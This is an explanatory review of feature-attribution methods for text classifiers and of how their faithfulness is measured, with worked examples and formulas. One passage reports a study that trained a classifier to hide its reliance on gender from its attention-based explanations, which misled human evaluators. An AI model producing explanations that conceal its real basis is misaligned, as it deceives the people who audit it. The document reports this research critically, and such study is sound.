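# Are feature-attribution explanations of text classifiers faithful, and do input-gradient regularisation and adversarial training improve them?

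## How does an attribution method score the words of a text?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. For text, an attribution method takes a document and the class the model predicted for it, and scores each word by how much it influenced that prediction. If a classifier marks a film review as positive, the scores should show whether the prediction depended on "superb" or on the director's name. Developers use such scores to catch mistakes. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, scored the words of questions for a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The model associated "how many" with a numeric answer, which is sensible, but it also associated the name "charles" with a yes-or-no answer, which is clearly an accident of the training data.

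An attribution method calculates a score for each word, but the scores can misrepresent what the model computed. An explanation is faithful if it reflects that computation, whether or not it looks sensible to a reader. Researchers have tried to make explanations more faithful by inventing better calculations and by changing how they train the classifier. Two of the training changes are penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (input-gradient regularisation) and training on inputs altered to mislead the model (adversarial training). Researchers disagree about how much these two changes help.

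### From a text to a probability

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. An encoder combines the embeddings to produce a new vector for each token, which also carries information about the token's neighbours. An output layer turns the encoder's output into a probability for each class. Below, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $e_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in it, and $F$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted.

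Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice for one text $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

which is zero when the model gives the correct label a probability of one and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The gradient of the loss lists how fast it changes when each weight in the model moves by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes this list by starting at the output and working back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, many times over. Running the model from text to probability is a forward pass; running backpropagation is a backward pass.

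Much of the work on faithful explanations uses BERT, a language model first trained on a large body of text to guess hidden words from the words around them. Chrysostomou's *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications* describes the next step, fine-tuning, which adds an output layer for the task and continues training on labelled examples for only a few passes over the data. The base version of BERT has 110 million weights and represents each token by 768 numbers.

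### Gradient, input times gradient and occlusion

Most attribution methods reuse backpropagation for a different purpose. They hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For images this is straightforward, since a pixel can get slightly brighter. A word cannot get slightly more "superb". As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, point out, tokens are discrete, so the gradient can reach back only as far as the embeddings. The plain gradient method therefore computes

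$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ij}}$$

for every number in every embedding. (For the correct label, the gradient of the loss at the embeddings is this same gradient multiplied by $-1/p$, so the two always point along the same line.)

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if a word's embedding changed slightly, not how much the word contributes to the current output. Input times gradient estimates that contribution by multiplying each number in the embedding by its gradient, $e_{ij} \, g_{ij}$. The product is exact in a linear model, where it equals the coefficient times the feature's value. In a neural network it is an approximation that treats the function as a straight line from zero to the current input.

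Occlusion, also known as word omission, needs no gradients. It deletes one token, usually by replacing its embedding with zeros, and records the change:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ without token } i).$$

A positive score means that the word supported the prediction. Chrysostomou also describes a variant that fills the gap with words BERT itself rates as likely in that position and averages over them, so the model always receives a complete text.

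Occlusion gives one number per token, but for BERT the gradient methods give 768, which must be combined into one. The common options are to take their sum, their mean, or their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The mean is the sum divided by a constant, so these two always put the tokens in the same order. The L2 norm can put them in a different order, and it also discards the sign, so it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

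### A worked example

Take the three-word review "Slow, superb film" and a model small enough to check by hand. Each embedding has two numbers, which one can read as praise and complaint. The model subtracts complaint from praise to get $u_i$ for each word. It passes $u_i$ through the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and flattens out towards $1$ and $-1$. It then adds up the three results, doubles the total to get a score $z$, and converts $z$ into the probability of "positive":

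$$u_i = e_{i1} - e_{i2}, \qquad z = 2\sum_i \tanh(u_i), \qquad F = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For this review $z$ is 1.20 and the probability is 0.77. The scores below all explain that probability.

| Word | Embedding | $u_i$ | Gradient (L2) | Input × gradient (sum) | Input × gradient (L2) | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.5 | 0.395 | −0.140 | 0.239 | −0.124 |
| superb | (2.2, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.443 |
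| film | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.497 | 0.035 | 0.275 | 0.037 |

Occlusion ranks "superb" first by a wide margin, because removing it lowers the probability of a positive label to 0.33 and changes the prediction to negative. The plain gradient ranks "film" first and "superb" last because of the shape of tanh. "Superb" has pushed its unit onto the flat part of the curve, where a small change in the input has almost no effect on the output. "Film" has added very little itself, but its unit is on the steep part, where a small change would matter. Input times gradient, summed, gives a third ranking by absolute value, with "slow" first.

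The ranking also depends on how the two numbers are combined. Input times gradient ranks "film" first with the L2 norm but last with the sum. The sum is useless for the plain gradient in this model because the gradients for praise and complaint are always equal and opposite, so every word gets a score of zero.

In the toy model the sum beats the L2 norm, but Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, found the reverse on real classifiers. They masked words in order of their scores and summarised how fast the model's performance dropped, so that lower values mean better scores. When BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, input times gradient got 57.0 with the mean and 37.1 with the L2 norm. Random scores got 56.1, slightly better than the mean. The gap between the mean and the L2 norm was about as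 large on tweets, but on long film reviews neither version beat random scores. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between words.

For the plain gradient, however, the choice made almost no difference in their tests (38.0 either way on the sentence pairs). The software probably took absolute values before averaging, since otherwise positive and negative gradients could cancel and the results would likely differ.

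Some papers use more than one option. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, define a token's score as the sum over its embedding but rank tokens by the L2 norm a paragraph later. Two studies that name the same attribution method can therefore rank words differently.

### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

The problem with "superb" is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so input times gradient is also zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output.

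Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to stop relying on the gradient at a single point. One chooses a baseline input $e'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (e_{ij} - e'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{ij}} \, d\alpha.$$

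In the one-variable case with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output. This property is called completeness, and it holds in general: the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Only summing the scores within each word's embedding preserves completeness. Taking their L2 norm loses it because negative scores can no longer offset positive ones.

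A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to check the total and add points if it is not close enough. For a machine-translation network, they needed 100 to 1,000 points.

The baseline is the main weakness when these methods are applied to text. A black image is a natural baseline for images, but there is no blank word. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros and admit that it corresponds to no valid text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit an unimportant word would have an embedding of zero. Zhang and colleagues are more wary of borrowing baselines from other fields. Geneticists can shuffle a DNA sequence to get a neutral reference, but a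 shuffled sentence may not be grammatical.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also starts from a baseline but takes one large step where integrated gradients takes many small ones. It runs the network on the real input and on the reference input, and notes for every unit $t$ the difference $\Delta t$ between the two runs. It then shares out each difference among the units that feed into it, so that the contributions $C$ add up:

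$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

DeepLIFT carries the shares back through the layers using multipliers, defined as $m = C_{\Delta x \Delta t} / \Delta x$. They replace derivatives and combine by a chain rule of the same form. At a nonlinear unit such as tanh, the simplest version (the Rescale rule) sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$, the average slope between the reference and the input. A unit therefore still passes its contribution back when its slope at the input is close to zero.

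In the film-review model, with zeros as the baseline and the score $z$ as the output to explain, both methods give 1.93 to "superb", −0.92 to "slow" and 0.20 to "film". These add up to 1.20, the value of $z$. Both methods also rank the words in the same order as occlusion does.

The methods agree there because the model's words do not interact before the final score, but they can disagree when words do interact. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which two inputs raise the output together until their sum passes 1, after which the output stops rising. With both inputs at 1, deleting either one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, as does the gradient. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give each input one half. A classifier could respond in the same way to a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and occlusion would then give both words a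 score of zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, show that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function but are wired differently. They consider this a fundamental weakness. Integrated gradients cannot have this fault because it depends only on gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues, who proposed DeepLIFT, reply that approximating the integral well takes extra computation and that the results can still be highly misleading. The objection about wiring seems more serious in principle, although someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its output might not mind an explanation that depends on its wiring.

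### Attention and scaled attention

Many text models already contain numbers that look like importance scores. An attention mechanism compares a query vector $q$ with the encoder's vector $h_i$ for each token, and turns the results into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp \phi(q, h_i)}{\sum_k \exp \phi(q, h_k)},$$

where $\phi$ is a measure of similarity. The model then takes the average of the $h_i$ with these weights and passes it on. Reading off $\alpha_i$ as the score of token $i$ costs nothing extra. BERT has many sets of attention weights, so one must also decide which to read. Li and colleagues take the mean of the weights that run from the first position, where BERT places a marker that opens the text, to all the others.

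Attention weights have no sign and aren't specific to a class, so a word with a large weight may have counted for or against the prediction. Scaled attention multiplies each weight by its gradient, $\alpha_i \, \partial F / \partial \alpha_i$, which ties the score to the predicted class. Both methods still have the problem that $\alpha_i$ is a weight on $h_i$, which already mixes in information from other words. Sundararajan and colleagues make the related objection that in a recurrent network with attention, which reads a text one token at a time, a word can also affect the output through the network's memory, which attention weights don't measure.

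### LIME and SHAP

Two further methods use only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and test a wider range of changes to the text than occlusion does. LIME makes many altered copies of the text, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the classifier's output may be flat across all the copies, in which case LIME misses a saturated word just as the gradient does.

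SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Start from an empty text, put the words back one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For a text of $l$ words,

$$a_i = \frac{1}{l!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ F(\text{words before } i, \text{ and } i) - F(\text{words before } i) \big].$$

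Twenty words can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways, so in practice one samples a few orders. Another shortcut is DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as the average of DeepLIFT scores over several baselines.

Two sound attribution methods can give different scores without either being wrong. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input determines the output all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both inputs take their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat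 subjective.

### What each method costs

The table counts the passes needed to explain one prediction for a text of $l$ tokens, including the pass that makes the prediction.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, input × gradient, scaled attention | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSHAP with $b$ baselines | $b + 1$ | $b$ |
| Integrated gradients with $m$ points | about $m$ | $m$ |
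| Occlusion | $l + 1$ | 0 |
| LIME with $s$ altered copies | about $s$, plus a linear fit | 0 |
| Shapley sampling with $r$ orders | about $r \times l$ | 0 |

Occlusion and Shapley sampling need far more computing than the plain gradient, and the gap grows with the length of the text. Atanasova and colleagues counted the operations each method needed for BERT. Occlusion took about 12 times as much computing as the plain gradient on sentence pairs averaging 27 tokens, and about 120 times as much on film reviews. Shapley sampling took roughly 330 times as much as the gradient on the sentence pairs and 4,500 times as much on the reviews.

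## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

Different attribution methods can rank the words of the same review differently, and the rankings alone do not show which to believe. The usual standard is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, informally define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they complain that many papers do not say which they are measuring. Researchers still use both criteria, for example to assess explanation methods for language models in *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

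Mistaking a sensible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Suppose a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds sensible but is unfaithful. She may rely on the prediction even though she would have rejected its real basis. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is sensible but unfaithful may be the worst combination.

### Plausible but unfaithful, faithful but implausible

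Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced a plausible but unfaithful explanation on purpose. Their classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers kept only one in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender became a strong clue. A recurrent network with attention reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words in place and 93.3% without them. The researchers then trained the network with an extra penalty,

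$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - A),$$

where $A$ is the total attention on the gender words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Attention on those words fell from 50.3% of the total to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

Three graduate students then looked at biographies with the high-attention words highlighted, 50 for each model. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for the original model and 2.67 for the penalised one. Yet the penalised model could hardly have kept its accuracy without using gender. Attention weights apply to vectors that already mix in neighbouring words, so a high weight on "medicine" can pass on information from "Ms." The students therefore found a false explanation nearly as convincing as the original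 one, although there were only three of them, and a model trained to hide its evidence is a poor guide to how often ordinary attention misleads.

The opposite case comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. It describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME explained one of its predictions with the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation was very probably right, and the fault lay in the classifier and its data rather than in LIME. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belong to the atheism class, so a classifier gains a lot by relying on it.

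A faithful score can also look wrong when the model is working well. Suppose one feature records the label plus some noise, and a second records only the noise. A good linear model subtracts the second from the first, even though the second has no statistical association with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and criticises gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP for giving them non-zero scores. That criticism is fair if the scores are meant to show which features are associated with the label, but the non-zero scores are correct if they are meant to show what the model computed.

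Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct explanations in advance. Comparing a method's scores with words that annotators marked as evidence measures plausibility, which is whether the model's evidence matches what people think it should be. This comparison is least useful when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation should then show the mistake.

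Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions does not establish that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

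### What the tests assume

Without human judges, a test has to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues make this kind of objection to DeepLIFT, arguing that its scores depend on how a network is wired. The assumption is doubtful, because two programs can produce the same sorted list by different procedures, and faithful explanations of those procedures would also differ.

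Other researchers apply a similar idea to a single model. They assume that if a model reaches much the same decision on two nearly identical texts, it must have reasoned about both in much the same way, and vice versa. An explanation that changes a lot after a harmless edit then counts as unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this is hard to test on text because text is discrete. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful, because if a small edit makes the model switch from one clue to another, a faithful explanation has to change too.

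The most common tests for text classifiers delete the top-scoring words to see whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words to see whether it stays the same (sufficiency). Both tests rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. They say they do not necessarily endorse this assumption, and it is easy to construct a model that violates it.

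### Why a single list of scores may not be enough

In a linear model the assumption holds. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give the example

$$f(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4,$$

where each $x_i$ is 1 or 0, which one can read as a word being present or absent. When all four words are present, the correct scores are simply the weights, and they predict the effect of any deletion. Removing the first two words, for instance, lowers the output by $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. Edin and colleagues then consider a model that uses "or" (written $\lor$) in place of some of the sums, $0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$, and here one can no longer read the scores off the weights.

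The difficulty is clearest with just two words. Take again the review with both "superb" and "wonderful", and let the model's output be 1 if it finds either word and 0 otherwise, so that $F = x_1 \lor x_2$. Removing either word changes nothing, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. If the scores $a_1$ and $a_2$ are additive, meaning that the scores of the deleted words should add up to the drop in the output, they must satisfy

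$$a_1 = 0, \qquad a_2 = 0, \qquad a_1 + a_2 = 1.$$

No two numbers do.

| Scores for the two words | Predicted drop, one word removed | Predicted drop, both removed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (occlusion) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| *Actual drop* | *0* | *1* | |

The scores of one third make the largest error as small as possible. The errors on the three deletions always add up to at least 1, so the largest cannot be below one third. A model that responds to two words only when both are present, such as "not" and "bad" in "not bad", has the opposite problem. Removing either word lowers the output by 1, which suggests scores of 1 and 1. These scores predict a drop of 2 when both words are removed, but the actual drop is still 1.

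The problem comes from giving each word one number, so a better attribution method would not help. A third score for the pair would fix the two-word case, but a complete record could need a number for every possible set of deleted words, and a text of 20 words has over a million such sets. Ribeiro and colleagues point out more generally that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the model completely.

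### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion without the algebra. An explanation is an approximation, so it leaves something out, and on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Researchers can therefore nearly always find a counterexample to a method's faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider the many papers that do so unproductive. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for others. They leave how to measure this as a challenge for the field.

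LIME already included one such measure. The measure is the error that LIME's linear model $g$ makes in matching the classifier $f$ on the altered copies $z$ of a text $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2.$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user an estimate of how faithful the explanation is on these copies, since there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the text. This estimate depends on the choice of copies. In the "or" example, scores of zero have no error if every copy lacks just one word, but a large error if some copies lack both.

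### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that for some questions, popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

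The user in these theorems wants to know whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when one feature moves a little from its current value. An example with a single feature $x$ shows why the user may not be able to tell from the feature's score. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and take two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises steadily with $x$. The second's climbs to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls, and is still falling as it passes through 1 at the input. By completeness the feature's score is 1 in both models, yet a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

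Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under their conditions. For any score, and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both. Suppose a user tries to detect some behaviour from the score alone. The test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the worst model in the class. The theorem states that

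$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and a coin toss already achieves equality.

The proof needs features that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of models must include piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions usually mislead on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images, and none of the datasets contained text.

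The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in the input, but this is not guaranteed for larger changes.

The theorems' implications for text are less clear. Embeddings are continuous, so the theorems cover small changes to an embedding, but users want to know what happens when a word is removed. A word is either present or absent, and the proof does not cover features with only two values. The "or" example does cover such features, and in it the Shapley value gives a score of one half to a word whose removal changes nothing.

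SHAP is designed only to divide up the total change from the baseline, which it does, but people use it to draw other conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's overall result. They advise users to state their question precisely and then query the model directly, as often as necessary. This can take many runs, about 20,000 in one of their examples with ten pixels. Occlusion, however, measures the effect of deleting one word with only one extra run.

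### A definition by interventions

A more recent definition makes the user's question part of what faithfulness means. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. An intervention is a specified change to the input, such as replacing a token with a mask, or to a quantity inside the model. Scores are faithful if they meet two conditions:

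- **Agreement.** For every intervention in the family, the change in output that the scores predict, $\hat\Delta$, is close to the change that actually occurs, $\Delta$, so that $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.
- **Validity.** The model's training included the altered states that the interventions create, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

We can use agreement to check whether scores meet the informal definition. In the "or" example, scores of zero agree perfectly if the family contains only single deletions, but if it also contains the double deletion, no additive scores agree with a tolerance below one third. Whether the scores are faithful therefore depends on which deletions the family contains, and the tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. Gradients often fail this condition because a slope need not predict the effect of removing a word.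 In the three-word review above, "superb" had the smallest gradient, yet removing it reversed the prediction.

The informal definition does not include the validity condition. When occlusion replaces a word's embedding with zeros, the model receives an input unlike anything in its training, and its output may change more because the input is unusual than because the word mattered. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by training their model on texts with masked tokens. It is less clear whether masked texts are valid inputs for a fine-tuned BERT classifier, because BERT saw masked words in its original training but fine-tuning normally uses complete texts.

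One can object that a model's response to a strange input is still something the model computes. If scores predicted that response correctly, the informal definition would give no reason to call them unfaithful, but the new one would. Validity therefore seems more like a requirement on the test than on the explanation. Agreement can also be easy to achieve. Madsen and colleagues calculate input scores by masking one token at a time and recording the change, so the scores match the effects of single maskings by construction, but they need not match the effect of masking two tokens together. The researchers also wrote the definition alongside a model they designed to satisfy it. When a model's makers call it inherently interpretable, Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing its explanations in the same way as any others.

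## How is faithfulness measured, and where do the measures mislead?

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators marked the evidence for each label. It set out the formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency that much later work uses.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Let $x$ be the full text, $\hat{y}$ the class the model predicts for it, $r$ the rationale (the top-scoring tokens) and $x \setminus r$ the text without the rationale. Then

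$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r).$$

High comprehensiveness is good because removing the evidence should weaken the prediction. Low sufficiency is good in this version because the evidence alone should preserve the prediction. Many later papers reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, which means readers have to check the direction before comparing numbers.

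Both formulas need a rationale of a definite length, whereas an attribution method scores every token. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average over several lengths, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For comprehensiveness it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big[ p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r_k) \big],$$

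where $K$ is 5 and $r_0$ is empty, so the first term is always zero. If the five deletions lower the probability by 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, the drops add up to 0.90 and the AOPC is 0.15.

An AOPC value means little without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also report the AOPC of random scores. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for the gradient, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. The two measures can rank methods differently. On the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, attention did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). DeYoung and colleagues offered the formulas as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

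### Dividing by the effect of removing everything

A model's default answer can distort both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the example of a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Annotators had highlighted the attacks, so in a harmless comment such as "makes sense . have a good one ." they highlighted nothing. The classifier also labels an empty text harmless. The empty rationale therefore got a sufficiency of 0.97 (on a scale where 1 is best) and a comprehensiveness of 0, and both scores reflect only the model's default answer of "harmless".

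Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, which is the drop in probability when one removes the whole text:

$$N = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \varnothing).$$

They then express each measure as a share of $N$, with sufficiency reversed so that higher is better for both:

$$\text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)}{N},$$

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)}{N}.$$

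Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for the class it predicted:

| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.95 |
| Rationale only | 0.85 |
| Text without the rationale | 0.70 |
| Empty text | 0.50 |

The null difference is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Keeping only the rationale produces a drop of 0.10, so normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.45 = 0.78. Removing the rationale produces a drop of 0.25, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. Without normalisation, as DeYoung and colleagues defined them, sufficiency would be 0.10 and comprehensiveness 0.25.

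The division makes both scores depend on the model's probability for an empty text. If that probability were 0.30 instead of 0.50 and nothing else changed, normalised sufficiency would rise to 0.85 and normalised comprehensiveness would fall to 0.38. Papers also define an empty text differently. Carton and colleagues remove the tokens, while *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) keeps the length of the text and sets everything in it to zero. A model may respond differently to these two inputs, so two papers can use the same name for slightly different quantities.

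Carton and colleagues also limit both scores to the range 0 to 1, which can hide differences. In the three-word review "Slow, superb film", deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.77 to 0.33, but deleting all three words lowers it only to 0.50, because that also removes the negative word "slow". The first drop divided by the second is about 1.6, which the limit reduces to 1.

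Carton and colleagues still warn against careless comparisons between models. They repeatedly measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human rationales during the training of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The model's accuracy levelled off after one pass over the data, but these scores sometimes kept fluctuating, even after normalisation. The best score that any ranking of the words could reach also differs between models, and dividing by $N$ does not correct for that.

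### The out-of-distribution objection

In the worked example, removing the rationale lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.70, but as with occlusion, some of that drop may occur because a text with missing words is unusual. The 0.85 for the rationale alone may be distorted in the same way, since the rationale is only a few disconnected words. The 0.50 for the empty text is even more doubtful, and both normalised scores depend on it.

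Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this usual form of the objection is not quite right. For one trained model, the change in input must have caused the drop, since nothing else changed. They worry instead about what determines the model's response to the altered input. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to label single words as positive or negative, and explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Every explanation then relies on the model's output for a lone mask. The fine-tuning data contained no such input, so the output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but this one partly reflects the random seed.

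Hase and colleagues can therefore accept that the model computes its response to a strange input and still argue that this response is little help in finding out what the model learned.

There is good evidence that masked texts are out of distribution for ordinary classifiers. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa in the usual way and then masked every token in the input. Only the text's length remained, so the models should have predicted the most common class, but they did worse than that baseline.

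How tokens are removed matters too. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on sentence pairs and on sentences from film reviews, deleted 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared five ways of deleting them. Each method deleted the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Using the mask token, or blocking the model's attention to the deleted positions, reduced accuracy least. For BERT on the film reviews, setting the embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Occlusion and integrated gradients often use zeroed embeddings.

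In these tests, filling the gaps with words that are likely under a language model regularly gave accuracy more than ten points below the best option, although it should have helped. Hase and colleagues interpret lower accuracy as a sign of a stranger input, which is doubtful here because the new words can change the meaning. If "dull" replaces "superb", the sentence is perfectly natural, but a classifier that predicts "negative" is marked wrong because the original label was "positive".

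### Retraining after removal

Training a new model on texts with gaps makes the gaps familiar to it. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test developed for image classifiers, takes this approach. For text, one masks the top-scoring 10% of tokens in every document, trains a new model on the result, measures its performance, and repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. If performance falls faster than with random masking, the scores identified information that mattered.

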